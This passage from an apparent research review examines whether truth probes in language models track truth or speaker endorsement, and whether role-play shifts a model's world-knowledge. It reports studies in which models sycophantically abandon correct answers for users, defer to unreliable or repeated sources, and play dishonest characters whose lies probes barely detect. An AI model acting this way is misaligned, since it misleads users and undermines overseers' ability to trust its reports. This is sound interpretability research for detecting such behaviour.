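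One possible test of a truth direction is whether it is stable. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested this in 21 models. They retrained probes after relabelling fictional or invented statements as true, including one about the made-up city of Norminsk, and measured what share of actually true statements the new probe no longer classified as true. That share was typically below 8% on every subject and below 2% for the locations of cities.

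The same models' answers were much less stable. When 100 statements about invented cities preceded a question, the typical model stopped accepting about half of the true statements it had accepted before. Statements about cities from fiction had a smaller effect (17–27%).

The experiment doesn't show that the models kept their internal beliefs while changing their answers. Relabelling changes the probe but not the activations, whereas putting the invented statements in the prompt changes the activations. The small losses show that the boundary between true and false stays mostly intact despite some odd training labels, but not how a fixed probe would have classified statements after the 100 invented ones. The study also counted "neither true nor false" as a withdrawal, though it is a fairly natural answer after a long list of places that don't exist.

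### Many directions in the same activations

Ying and colleagues argue against searching for a single truth direction. They claim that some directions in a model separate true from false on almost any subject, others do so only within one domain, and many fall in between. A probe trained on one domain usually picks up a mixture of these directions.

In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on datasets of any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the others. This transfer is impressive, but including fiction makes it harder to interpret. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is labeled true in the data, although neither Frodo nor Mordor exists. A direction that represents this sentence the same way as a fact about boiling water can't be tracking only truth about the world. It may be tracking agreement with an established account, which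 for ordinary facts is the same as truth about the world.

The probes did barely better than chance on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs near 0.55. In one dataset, the model gave up its original answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed relevant expertise. In the other, the model had instructions to pretend to be a dishonest person. Since the user then expected falsehoods, the researchers labelled true statements as lies.

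The second failure is informative because the labels in this dataset are reversed. A probe that tracked only truth about the world should have scored near 0, and one that tracked only the expected answer should have scored near 1. A score in the middle suggests that the probe tracked both and the two roughly cancelled out, although a probe that tracked neither would score the same.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets, it did well on each of them, including the data with reversed labels. They take this as evidence for a general truth direction. But within the dishonest-person data, the probe must have ranked false statements above true ones, so "truth" is a misleading name for what it tracks. It might be better described as tracking whether a statement is the honest or expected one in the circumstances.

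Lampinen and colleagues labeled opposite-day answers the other way, marking an answer as factual only if it was really true, and their probe also worked on that kind of prompt. The models differ, but together these results suggest that activations contain enough information for either probe, and that the researcher's labels determine which property the "factuality direction" encodes.

Training a model to be an assistant also changes how these directions relate to one another. Probes trained on factual, definitional, logical and fictional truths detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the pre-trained Llama 70B model, but only 0.62 in the chat version. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation between the directions may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. They haven't shown that it causes the sycophancy, but the drop in AUROC does show that what a probe measures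 can depend on post-training as well as on the conversation.

The angle between two directions can also be misleading. Activations vary along relatively few dimensions, so two probes can point in very different directions and still classify almost identically. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary angle between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well they transferred, while a measure that gives more weight to the dimensions along which activations vary most explained 98%.

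Even a direction that detects truth well may not affect what a model says. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering along most of the domain-specific directions increased the model's preference for correct answers, by 0.05 in log probability on average, while steering along the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small. Ying and colleagues point out that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which may be why steering along it reduced the preference for correct answers on a test of factual knowledge. A general probe might still be useful for monitoring, but its success would be weak evidence that it measures the estimate of the world the model uses to answer.

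If factuality directions partly encode the source, they should overlap with directions that separate characters. Mahadik and Skapars come close to testing this. To find the axes for deception, they had a small Llama model play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker. The default assistant lay near the honest group. Their character-based probes usually transferred better than ordinary probes, and the gains were largest where ordinary probes had done badly. Much of the information used to detect deception therefore seems to be about character.

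They did not study factual truth, so no one has tested whether these axes overlap with a factuality direction. Researchers could remove the component along such character axes from Gemma's factuality direction and score the chakras answers again. If the right answers then scored as factual, the original probe's scores had depended on the character of a believer as well as on the facts.

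## Predictions that separate speaker inference from corruption

Speaker inference and corruption can produce the same false answer about chakras. They should produce different results when an experimenter changes who speaks next, who spoke before or what the answer is for, while keeping the evidence about the world the same. Six tests follow from this. Some familiar observations can't distinguish the two explanations because both predict them.

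### Observations that fit both explanations

A changed answer is consistent with both speaker inference and corrupted knowledge, and so is a reversed probe. Switching to another measure of confidence doesn't solve this problem, because the measures disagree. Tran took four measures from the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. The model's stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when accuracy was flat or rising. On the same turns, the probability of the answer's wording and the frozen probe's score often rose. When Tran asked the model whether its own answer was true, the probability of "true" barely moved unless the user had argued for a wrong answer. A researcher who recorded only one measure would therefore have reached a conclusion that depended on which one they chose.

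Corruption could also explain the similar effects of replayed and live conversations, which Lampinen and colleagues count in favour of role-play. If text about chakras can corrupt an estimate, it can do so whether the model wrote it or an experimenter pasted it in. A more useful test would compare the model's answers when it takes part in a conversation with its answers when it reads the same material as an observer. *BayesBench* did this with accounts of social disputes, and found a persistent bias towards the user when the model took part.

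Recovery in a fresh chat doesn't help separate the two explanations either, because the weights never changed. A fresh chat returns the model to its default answer, whether or not that answer is right. Tran collected 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong after the user asked again, and starting a new chat corrected none of them.

### Scope

If the model has inferred that the speaker believes in chakras, what it represents as factual should shift to match such a person's whole outlook. The shift should extend to subjects the conversation never mentioned, such as astrology, but should not affect facts that believers accept, such as the speed of sound. The model should also continue to represent as false any false claims that believers reject, such as the claim that the throat chakra is in the knee.

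If the transcript has corrupted the model's estimate of the world, the shift should track the transcript's claims and other claims that resemble them or follow from them. A model that had merely come to associate chakras with truth might accept the claim about the knee.

These patterns overlap, because anyone who really changed their mind about chakras would have some reason to reconsider auras too. The most informative claims are ones that believers tend to hold for social reasons and that nothing in the transcript supports, such as the claim that vaccines can't be trusted. The experimenter also needs to know what a believer thinks. One way is to ask the model, in a fresh context, to predict a believer's answers to every question, and then check whether the shifts match.

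A match between the shift and the speaker's beliefs can still be misleading if any unusual context would have produced it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested this by giving Llama 3.3 70B 32 questions and answers about a historical person's life, without naming the person, and scoring false statements with a truth probe. The scores of falsehoods the person would have believed fell by 0.88 less than the scores of falsehoods the person would have rejected. But facts about other historical people produced a gap of 0.67, and general encyclopaedia-style facts produced a gap of about 0.33. Much of the apparent fit was therefore not specific to the speaker, at least in this model. In Qwen 3 8B, only the matching biography produced a positive gap. A test of scope needs a control transcript from a different speaker of a similar kind.

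### Attribution

The experimenter can keep the transcript the same and change the question, asking the model what the last speaker would say, what a well-informed stranger would say, or what is true.

In the worked example, it is useful to ask how likely a reliable stranger is to affirm the absurd claim, because the answer depends on the model's own credence. If that credence is still 0.01, the model should expect the stranger to affirm the claim with a probability of about 0.06. If the transcript has raised the credence to 0.8, the expected probability should be 0.77. A credulous speaker affirms the claim with probability 0.9 in both cases, so asking in the believer's voice reveals nothing about the model's estimate of the world.

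A correct answer given as a different speaker does not rule out corruption. A model with a corrupted estimate of the facts about chakras might still reproduce what physicians usually say about them. Asking about the actual world avoids this problem, but believers also talk about what is "actually" true, so the model might keep answering as a believer. If a single phrasing fails to restore the correct answer, it may be because the phrasing did not end the role, not because the model's knowledge is corrupted.

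The model might also be changing its answers to accommodate the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on four recent models, including Claude Opus 5. They told the models that either the user or only an independent grader would see the answer, and that the score depended only on factual correctness. A user's false claim moved the answers by a similar amount in both conditions, which makes approval-seeking an unlikely cause. The finding doesn't separate speaker inference from corruption, because a model could be continuing the user's line of thought even when the user won't see the answer.

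A more direct approach is to look for both answers in the activations at once. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which probes on two 7-billion-parameter models separately decoded what a story's character believed and what was true in the story. Decoding both the believer's answer and the true one after the chakras transcript would be strong evidence for speaker inference.

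Failing to find both would be weaker evidence for corruption. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that a small part of the activations held the colour, and swapping its contents changed the model's answers about reality roughly as much as its answers about Anna's belief. A different part, active at the question, determined whether the model answered about the belief or about reality. So a model can answer both questions correctly without storing a separately labelled value for each. Because it uses the context again when the question arrives, a probe applied halfway through the transcript could miss an answer the model would give if asked.

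In these experiments the text supplies the true colour, but in the chakras transcript the truth has to come from the model's weights, which may be harder. Attention heads could provide another test. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports heads in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-14B that track whether a representation, such as a character's belief or an outdated photograph, differs from the current state of the world. If similar heads in Gemma responded throughout the chakras transcript, that would suggest the model still had an estimate of the world to compare with the speaker's claims.

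### Source

If the model is making inferences about the speaker, the same sentence should change its credence a lot when a reliable source says it, and hardly at all when the speaker is a fictional character or someone who will say anything. Corruption would produce a shift that does not depend on the source, or that is larger than the source can justify.

For multiple-choice questions, this standard can be exact. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, told models that a predictor had chosen one of four options, and stated how often it was right. If it is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, its choice should multiply the odds of that option by

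r ÷ [(1 − r)/3] = 3r/(1 − r).

When a predictor that is right 90% of the time chooses one of four options, the odds of that option should be multiplied by 27. If the predictor is right 25% of the time, which is chance, the odds shouldn't change. At 10%, they should fall to a third of their previous value, because the choice is evidence against the option. Guo and colleagues found that two small models moved substantially towards the chosen option even when its source was right 25% of the time or never.

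The answers shift more than the evidence allows, but the models may not be giving the claim any more credence. Guo and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded models for following hints, in which case a model might pick the suggested option out of habit. Testing for corruption requires making the same comparison with a probe, or with questions asked outside the role.

A model that rarely changes its answer can also appear to discount unreliable speakers, even if it barely distinguishes them from reliable ones. Shapira and colleagues recorded how often models adopted an answer that conflicted with their own. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a more credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 resisted most suggestions from either source, and its rate differed between them by only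 6 percentage points, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5. A small shift after fiction or quotation is therefore informative only if the same words from a credible source produce a larger one.

Repetition is another confound. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a study of how wording affects models' probabilities, cites earlier work which found that models favor institutional sources over individuals and social media, but that this preference reverses once a claim from a less credible source appears several times. Claims recur in long transcripts, so each claim should appear the same number of times in every version of a transcript.

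The source's reliability should also be relevant to the subject. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) gives fictional informants a record of accuracy, then has them explain the same event in either natural or spiritual terms. A good record on everyday matters may not be strong evidence of reliability about spirits, so if the record has less effect on spiritual claims, the model may be sensibly giving it less weight there.

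*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, applies the idea to fiction. It puts a work such as fan fiction in the model's context and asks a factual question that the work happens to answer. The model should decline to answer instead of copying from the story. This is close to the comparison that Lampinen and colleagues' science-fiction transcripts left open, but the benchmark scores what models write, not what they represent as true.

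### Course

How the shift develops over a conversation can be as informative as its final size. In the worked example, credence in a speaker's first absurd claim rose to about 0.07, then fell as further absurd claims showed the speaker to be unreliable. Meanwhile, the probability that the speaker would make another absurd claim kept rising. A model that infers the speaker and the world together should show both patterns. If the conversation corrupts the model's world knowledge instead, credence in the first claim should keep rising or stay high as the transcript continues.

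Credence in the first absurd claim could also fall because the claim is no longer recent, since models tend to give recent evidence extra weight. The control is to follow that claim with two obvious truths from the same speaker. If each truth had a prior probability of 0.99, credence in the absurd claim should stay at about 0.07 under speaker inference, because the truths make the speaker slightly more trustworthy. If it falls as far as it does after two more absurd claims, the cause is forgetting rather than speaker inference.

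A result with no rise is harder to interpret, because a model that infers the speaker's type from the opening words would never assign the first claim a high probability, and a rise to 0.07 might be too small for a probe to detect. The test would work best if the speaker begins plausibly and the claims are surprising but not ridiculous.

In one *BayesBench* task, a simulated patient reports symptoms over several turns, and the model must judge how urgent the case is. Some patients exaggerate and others play their symptoms down, so "worst pain ever" could mean a minor complaint or a critical one. The correct judgement depends only on the illness, but the model has to infer the patient's style to interpret the reports. Larger models inferred the style more reliably but still tended to push moderately urgent cases towards the extremes, so inferring the style did not guarantee an accurate judgement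 of urgency. The task doesn't test the predicted rise and fall, because it has no exact Bayesian answer for comparison and no absurd claim that later claims discredit.

### Correction

Suppose the transcript ends with a reliable note that the speaker was an actor reading a script. If the conversation changed only what the model inferred about the speaker, its answers about the world should return to what they were before the conversation. If some of the shift remains, that would suggest the transcript changed the model's estimate of the world and the note did not fully reverse the change.

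Bayes' rule gives a stricter version of the test, because the order of the evidence should not change a predictor's final credence. An experimenter can put a note that the speaker is reading a script at the beginning of one transcript and at the end of an otherwise identical one. Any difference in credence between the two is an error in updating. If credence in the claims is higher with both versions than with no transcript, the model has given weight to testimony that the note gave it reason to ignore.

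The note should come from someone other than the Assistant. In the Gemma experiment that partly reversed the chakras shift, the Assistant criticised its own earlier replies, which gave the model a new role to play as well as new information.

Models also handle corrections badly. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested ten models on a rule: choose the candidate who has priority, or the highest scorer if nobody has priority. If candidate B has both priority and the highest score, B is still the right choice after the user withdraws B's priority. The models' accuracy was 100% before the withdrawal. Afterwards, it was 46.7% when the answer should have stayed the same and 93.1% when it should have changed. When the models wrote a brief reason before answering, the 46.7% rose to 74.5%.

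A model may drop a claim because any withdrawal prompts it to change its answer, and this could look like the clean recovery that speaker inference predicts. A test can check for this by including some claims that a textbook passage in the same transcript also supports. The model should still treat those claims as true after the speaker is revealed to be an actor. If it abandons them too, its recovery on the chakras questions is not evidence that it had represented the speaker's beliefs separately from facts about the world.

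Recovery may also be temporary. As *Hearsay or Fact?* recounts, the psychologists Hovland and Weiss found in 1951 that people discount an untrustworthy source's message at first, but the discount fades with time. To test this, an experimenter could follow the note with several thousand words of conversation on another subject, then ask about chakras again.

### Use

A model's estimate of what is true should affect its decisions, even those unrelated to the character who made the claim. After the chakras transcript ends, a new user might ask the model to divide a fixed research budget between proposals, one of which depends on chakras being real. That proposal should get more money than it would in a fresh chat if the transcript raised the model's credence in chakras, but no more if the model had only taken on a speaker's point of view.

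Testing a model's decisions in medical emergencies could miss a real change in what it represents as true, because post-training may have taught it to recommend a doctor for chest pain whatever it represents as true about energy healing. Advice to the original user could wrongly suggest a change, since a model with an accurate view of the world might still recommend a chakra workshop to someone who enjoys them.

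*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* includes two related tests. In one, the model has made a false claim in character and the user replies, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, the user asks a follow-up question whose answer depends on the claim. The instructions to play the character stay in place, so both tests measure commitment within the role. The models' willingness to defend individual statements correlated only weakly with those statements' truth-probe scores (0.21), so neither measure is a good substitute for the other.

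### A crossed experiment

Each of these tests has a way to fail, but an experiment can combine them so that one test's weakness matters less. It starts with claims that vary independently in truth and in whether the speaker accepts them. For the chakras speaker, they might include these:

| | Speaker endorses | Speaker rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | Slow breathing can lower the heart rate | Homeopathic remedies work no better than a placebo |
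| False | Blocked chakras cause illness | Meditation makes people blind |

The experiment needs two probes, one for whether a claim is true and one for whether the current speaker endorses it. Their training data should include many other speakers, with some endorsing claims that others reject. For example, "The Earth is flat" is false whoever is speaking, but a flat-earther endorses it and most astrologers reject it. If each claim always had the same endorsement label, the endorsement probe could learn to recognise old-fashioned or mystical statements without using any information about the speaker.

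Researchers would then ask about each claim in two ways, with one question that continues the role-play and another that ends it and asks about the actual world. They would record activations just before the answer and again after each of the two possible answers. Both answers must follow the same transcript, as a test by von Klinski and colleagues shows. They tested a probe based on asking the model whether it had just lied. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe's AUROC was 0.901 when true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones followed a character prompt, but 0.328 when both followed the character prompt. The higher score had apparently depended largely on the difference between the prompts.

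A final test would put the same sentences about chakras in several transcripts, presenting them as the Assistant's sincere statements, a leaflet the user quotes, a character's lines in a novel, or testimony from sources with a good record on the subject. A transcript of the same length on another topic would provide the baseline.

The table gives predictions, not results. It covers the transcript in which the Assistant speaks sincerely but gives no good evidence, so hardly any change in world credence is warranted. Each question is about the actual world unless its row mentions the role.

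| Measurement | Prediction: speaker inference only | Prediction: corruption only | Prediction: both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth probe, true claims the speaker endorses | Scores as true | Scores as true | Scores as true |
| Truth probe, true claims the speaker rejects | Scores as true | Moves towards false | Moves part of the way |
| Truth probe, false claims the speaker endorses | Scores as false | Moves towards true | Moves part of the way |
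| Truth probe, false claims the speaker rejects | Scores as false | Scores as false, unless the damage spreads to related claims | Mostly scores as false |
| Endorsement probe, questions in the role | Follows the speaker | Moves only as far as the truth probe | Follows the speaker |
| Answers in the role | The speaker's | Wrong where the estimate has changed | The speaker's |
| Answers outside the role | Correct | Wrong where the estimate has changed | Wrong on some claims |
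| Truth probe, same words in a novel or leaflet | Hardly moves | Moves about as much | Moves less, but more than it should |
| Answers after the speaker is unmasked | Correct | Some errors remain | A few errors remain |

The endorsement probe is most useful for distinguishing corruption from a mixed result. If the conversation only corrupted the model's estimate of what is true, the model would still take the speaker to be its usual truthful Assistant, who endorses whatever the model considers true, so both probes would move together. In a mixed result, the endorsement probe would move all the way to the speaker's view, while the truth probe would move only part of the way.

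The transcript of good testimony tests whether the truth probe can detect a warranted belief change. If the probe's score doesn't change even when several reliable sources agree, then a stable score after the role-play is weak evidence that the model's beliefs stayed the same.

A truth probe that partly measures endorsement would also move part of the way, which could be mistaken for a mixed result. A bare instruction to play a believer in chakras helps to measure this contamination. The instruction contains no argument or testimony, so it gives the model almost no reason to change its estimate of the world, and any movement in the truth score is probably contamination. Researchers could subtract that movement from the movement after the full transcript and count only the remainder as evidence of corruption.

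*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* comes closest to this design. It uses 120 statements per category for each of 15 historical characters. The categories include falsehoods the character would have believed and truths the character would have rejected. A probe was 95.2% accurate at separating falsehoods a character would have believed from falsehoods the character would have rejected, and its direction was almost unrelated to the truth probe's. This suggests that researchers can measure truth and endorsement separately.

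However, one group of falsehoods contains discredited theories and the other contains fabrications and errors that people had already recognised at the time, so the second probe may detect that difference instead of the character's view. The researchers matched topics between the two groups of falsehoods but not between the two groups of truths, so any fall in the truths that a character rejects is harder to interpret. The characters also come from instructions, short biographies or further training, whereas in the chakras case a character emerges over a conversation.

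## Whether the shifts follow what the context supports

Nobody can calculate how far a conversation about chakras should shift a model's estimate of the world, but logic gives a firmer standard for simpler texts. If one sentence entails another, accepting the first should make the second more probable, while a string of random letters should make no difference. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic test of whether truth probes behave this way.

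### Premises, hypotheses and random letters

Schouten and colleagues gave models a premise followed by a hypothesis. Some pairs came from EntailmentBank, a dataset built on school science questions. One prompt contains the question of whether New York's shortest period of daylight comes in December or June, followed by two premises labeled "correct", that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in that hemisphere's winter. The hypothesis is that "December" is the correct answer. Replacing "December" with "June" gives a hypothesis that the premises contradict. Other pairs came from SNLI, a dataset of statements about photographs that the models could not see.

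The models were Llama 2, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and OLMo 7B, with and without instruction tuning (training to follow instructions). The researchers trained some probes on hypotheses alone and others on hypotheses that followed affirmed premises. If p(h) is the probability that a probe gives a hypothesis on its own, and p(h; q⁺) is the probability after an affirmed premise, then the premise effect is

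PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h).

Premises should raise the probability of a hypothesis they entail and lower the probability of one they contradict. On EntailmentBank, a logistic regression probe for Llama 2 7B showed both shifts, even though it was trained without premises. It gave entailed hypotheses an average probability of 0.50 alone and 0.78 after their premises, while the average for contradicted hypotheses fell from 0.50 to 0.24.

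The researchers also defined four error scores, each expressed as a multiple of the premise effect. The table lists the scores for this probe and for one trained with premises.

| What the score measures | Trained without premises | Trained with premises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift after a premise scrambled into random letters | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| Shift after an unrelated premise | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Shift in the original direction after the prompt calls the premise incorrect | 0.21 | 0.08 |
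| Difference between calling the premise correct and calling it incorrect | 1.36 | 1.16 |

A score of 1 means the shift was as large as the one the relevant premise caused. For the probe trained without premises, random letters therefore shifted the hypothesis about as much as the relevant premise did.

This is less damning than it sounds, partly because the scores for irrelevant text ignore direction, so random letters may have pushed some hypotheses up and others down. The prompts also labelled the scrambled premises "correct", and the probe read the model's activations at the word "correct" or "incorrect" after the hypothesis. The shift could therefore come from a tendency to predict one "correct" after another, without any inference from the letters. In EntailmentBank, the unrelated premises were distractors on the same subject, and could be relevant. For example, a question about why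 fog reduces visibility came with the statement that clouds and dust block visible light.

Training the probe with premises roughly halved both scores, but much of that improvement may come from the scores' denominator, the premise effect, which grew on average from about 0.27 to 0.41. Multiplying each score by the average effect suggests that the shift from random letters fell only from about 0.28 to 0.21 and that the shift from unrelated premises stayed at about 0.24. This estimate is rough because the scores are averages of ratios, not ratios of averages, but it suggests that training with premises made the probe better at responding to relevant text without making it much better at ignoring other text.

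### Accepting an assertion or judging it

A prompt can also label a true premise as incorrect. A model that accepts the prompt's assertions should treat the premise as false, so a hypothesis that the premise supports should become less probable or return to its starting probability. The label should have no effect on a model that relies on what it has already learned, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and the hypothesis should gain as much support as before.

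The table's last two scores measure departures from these two patterns. The third score penalises a model that keeps moving in the original direction after a denial, and the fourth penalises one that responds differently to affirmation and denial. A model that responds to premises cannot score zero on both.

Llama 2 7B fell between the two patterns. With the probe trained without premises, the average probability of an entailed hypothesis was 0.78 after an affirmed premise, 0.59 after a denied one, and 0.50 with no premise. Denying the premise removed about two-thirds of the increase. The rest could have arisen because the model already represented the premise as true from training, or because the premise mentioned relevant words.

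The photographs help separate these possibilities, because the model has no independent knowledge of what they show. After a denied description, a hypothesis that the description would have supported should not become more probable. But the same kind of probe gave such hypotheses an average of 0.71 after a denied description and 0.67 after an affirmed one. For a probe trained with affirmed descriptions, the averages were 0.81 after a denial and 0.90 after an affirmation. Someone who hears that "four children are playing in some water" is an incorrect description might still suspect that the picture involves children and water, but it is hard to see why the denial should provide nearly as much support as the affirmation.

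Schouten and colleagues found that, in the later layers of OLMo, the instruction-tuned version leaned more towards treating assertions as true than the base version did, even when they conflicted with its own evaluation. A long role-play consists largely of assertions, so a chat model that accepts them could shift its estimate of the world without inferring that the speaker is unusual.

The researchers also tested whether the direction has a causal role. In Llama 2 13B, they pushed the activations over affirmed premises towards "false" in layers 8 to 14, then measured the hypothesis along the same direction. Entailed hypotheses became less probable and contradicted ones more probable, by at most about ten percentage points. So the model uses something along this direction when it evaluates later sentences. But both probabilities moved towards 0.5, which would happen whether the model treated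 the premise as false or merely gave it less weight.

### How context rotates a truth vector

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, studied newer models and longer passages, such as fact-checks, film synopses and legal bills. They instructed each model to support or refute a statement, with and without a passage of context, and recorded the activations just before it wrote its reply. For each statement, they subtracted the activations for the false reply from those for the true one to get a "truth vector". They then measured how far context rotated this vector and whether it made the vector longer.

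In the early layers, the vectors with and without context were nearly at right angles. The angle between them narrowed in the middle layers, then either held steady or widened again. Context usually made the vectors longer, which means it increased the separation between the two replies.

Context can weaken a fixed probe's reading considerably without reversing it. If context rotates a vector by an angle θ and multiplies its length by m, a probe along the original direction measures m·cos θ times the original separation. For example, a 60° rotation with a 20% increase in length leaves 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 of that separation. The reading reverses only when the rotation exceeds 90°.

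Adarsh and colleagues used passages from a dataset designed to contradict or agree with what models already know. To test whether relevance mattered, they replaced these passages with random characters, random words, grammatical nonsense, Wikipedia paragraphs or passages that belonged to other statements. The table shows how many degrees further the relevant passage rotated the vector in the final layer than the irrelevant text did. A negative number means that the irrelevant text rotated it further.

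| Model | Contradicting passage vs random characters | Contradicting passage vs another statement's passage | Agreeing passage vs random characters | Agreeing passage vs another statement's passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 15.0 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.4 | 13.0 | 2.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.0 | −0.8 | −4.1 | −9.1 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 2.3 | 2.0 | −3.1 | −1.8 |

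The contradicting passages caused the clearest extra rotation, especially in the two larger models. This is reasonable, because a passage that agrees with the model provides little reason for the vector to change. But unrelated passages, which provide no reason for a change either, rotated the vector further than agreeing passages did in three of the four models.

In the smaller models, relevant text differed from random text mainly in its effect on the vector's length. In SmolLM3, a contradicting passage increased the vector's relative length by 0.35 more than random characters did, while the difference in rotation was only 2.3°. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that smaller models have fewer dimensions in which to represent different contexts as different directions. This remains a guess, because the comparison covers only two larger and two smaller models, from different families. On the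 legal datasets, relevant passages often had no more effect than random text, perhaps because the models processed the dense legal language poorly.

These measurements provide limited evidence about truth because they don't depend on which statements are labeled "true" and which "false". Swapping the labels on a statement would reverse both of its vectors, leaving their lengths and the angle between them unchanged, so the results would be identical if every label in the data were wrong. The study therefore measures how context changes the representation of supporting versus refuting a statement. Steering along the vectors flipped the models' outputs, which shows that the vectors affect what a model writes, but their rotation and length did not consistently track changes in the probability of "True" and "False".

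### Whether reliability changes the answer

Neither study varied who made the claims, although how much a claim should count depends on its source. Several experiments from 2026 did, but most measured the models' answers instead of their activations.

When a source suggests an answer to a question with four options, raising the source's stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should, by Bayes' rule, make the odds of that answer 361 times as high. Guo and colleagues found that it made them only about 4.3 times as high in Qwen 3.5 2B and 1.5 times as high in Gemma 4 E2B. A suggestion from "a malicious actor" trying to mislead the model still raised the odds of the suggested answer by about 55% on average, and one attributed to the user's dog raised them at least sevenfold. Both models moved away from an option when a professor said it was wrong, so they could use negative evidence that the prompt stated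 directly.

Larger models vary. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports how often four models followed a wrong suggestion from a source with a stated reliability:

| Model | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

A source that is right 90% of the time deserves a lot of weight, even when it happens to be wrong, so Gemma's rate in the last column, the highest of any model, is not necessarily a sign of gullibility. Qwen3-32B is more concerning because the stated reliability made almost no difference to its answers. GPT-5.4 was also nearly insensitive to reliability, but it rarely followed any source. How much each model should have deferred also depends on its initial confidence, which these rates don't measure.

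Models can also shift towards a claim that is merely repeated. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting tables of facts about invented people, places and organisations, so the models could not use stored knowledge to choose between them. The models generally preferred a government source to a social media user. When two users each supplied a table that contradicted the government's, the models' preferences shifted towards the users by an average of 34 percentage points. The shift was only 6 points when a single table named both users as its sources, but 30 points when one user's table appeared twice.

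The number of copies therefore mattered much more than the number of witnesses, although a second copy from the same witness adds no evidence. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition helped but was usually not enough. Repetition could plausibly corrupt a model's estimate in a long conversation, because the participants keep returning to the same claims.

A source can also look reliable when it isn't. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed models a workplace discussion in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. One source sometimes supported its estimate with an impossible statistic, such as a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. With a sample that size and a customer retention rate of about 75%, the interval should be about 3.5 points wide.

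When Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the claim in isolation, it identified this flaw every time. In the discussion, a lone source with impossible statistics influenced its estimates almost as much as one with valid statistics (0.67 against 0.68, where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the lone source). These scores combine three subjects, and the flaws in the other two were sometimes harder to spot. Prompting models to check the statistics reduced their trust in valid figures as well as false ones.

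*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* describes Learn2Discern, a benchmark that distinguishes misjudging a source's reliability from failing to use a correct judgement. The retention example looks like a failure to use a judgement the model can make. If the same happens in a long role-play, a model could identify a claim about chakras as baseless when asked about it in isolation, yet still give it weight in the conversation.

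Shapira and colleagues found it difficult to remove unwarranted shifts while leaving warranted ones intact. They identified 1,000 weights in each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B that supported giving in to a user's false claims. Setting these weights to zero reduced that behaviour and left general abilities largely intact, but it also made the models less likely to accept corrections from credible sources, including correct ones. A search using only claims from reliable sources recovered about a third of the same weights, whereas repeating the original search with different examples recovered 70–85%. This suggests that warranted and unwarranted updates depend on some of the same weights, though probably not all.

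### When the context contradicts stored knowledge

Even when the source is known, the right response depends on the task. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gives the example of a document that names the wrong director of a film. The model should repeat the error if the user asks for an answer based on the document, but give the real director if the user asks for the model's own knowledge. A changed answer is evidence of a changed estimate only in the second case.

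Models have trouble separating the task of answering from their own knowledge from the task of answering from a passage. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that conflicting passages lowered performance even when models were told to use only their own knowledge. Less plausible passages lowered it less, as expected if models weigh the context against what they know. Models' knowledge also interfered when the task was to answer from the passage. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower if the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted its knowledge. In *The SMeL Test*, an unreliable source influenced 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries even when the model was told to ignore it and had a Reuters article to rely on.

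In these results, stored knowledge still interferes when a model should be following the passage, so context is unlikely to simply overwrite that knowledge. Models also cannot reliably ignore the context when asked to. A model could therefore give a wrong answer about chakras "in the actual world" because the context interferes as it answers, even if it still has access to the right answer.

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test of whether a model changes its answers only when the context warrants it. The test would pair the same question with a verified update, a plausible false update, insufficient evidence, or an instruction to answer within a fictional document. It would also vary the source's authority separately from how persuasive its writing is. A model that had merely become easier to persuade would also change its answer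 when the context didn't warrant it.

### The model or the probe?

Some of the sensitivity to irrelevant text comes from the probe, because training on isolated sentences doesn't train it to ignore a preceding passage. In the secret-bit game, Jayabahu fixed a similar failure by fitting the probe on a mixture of contexts.

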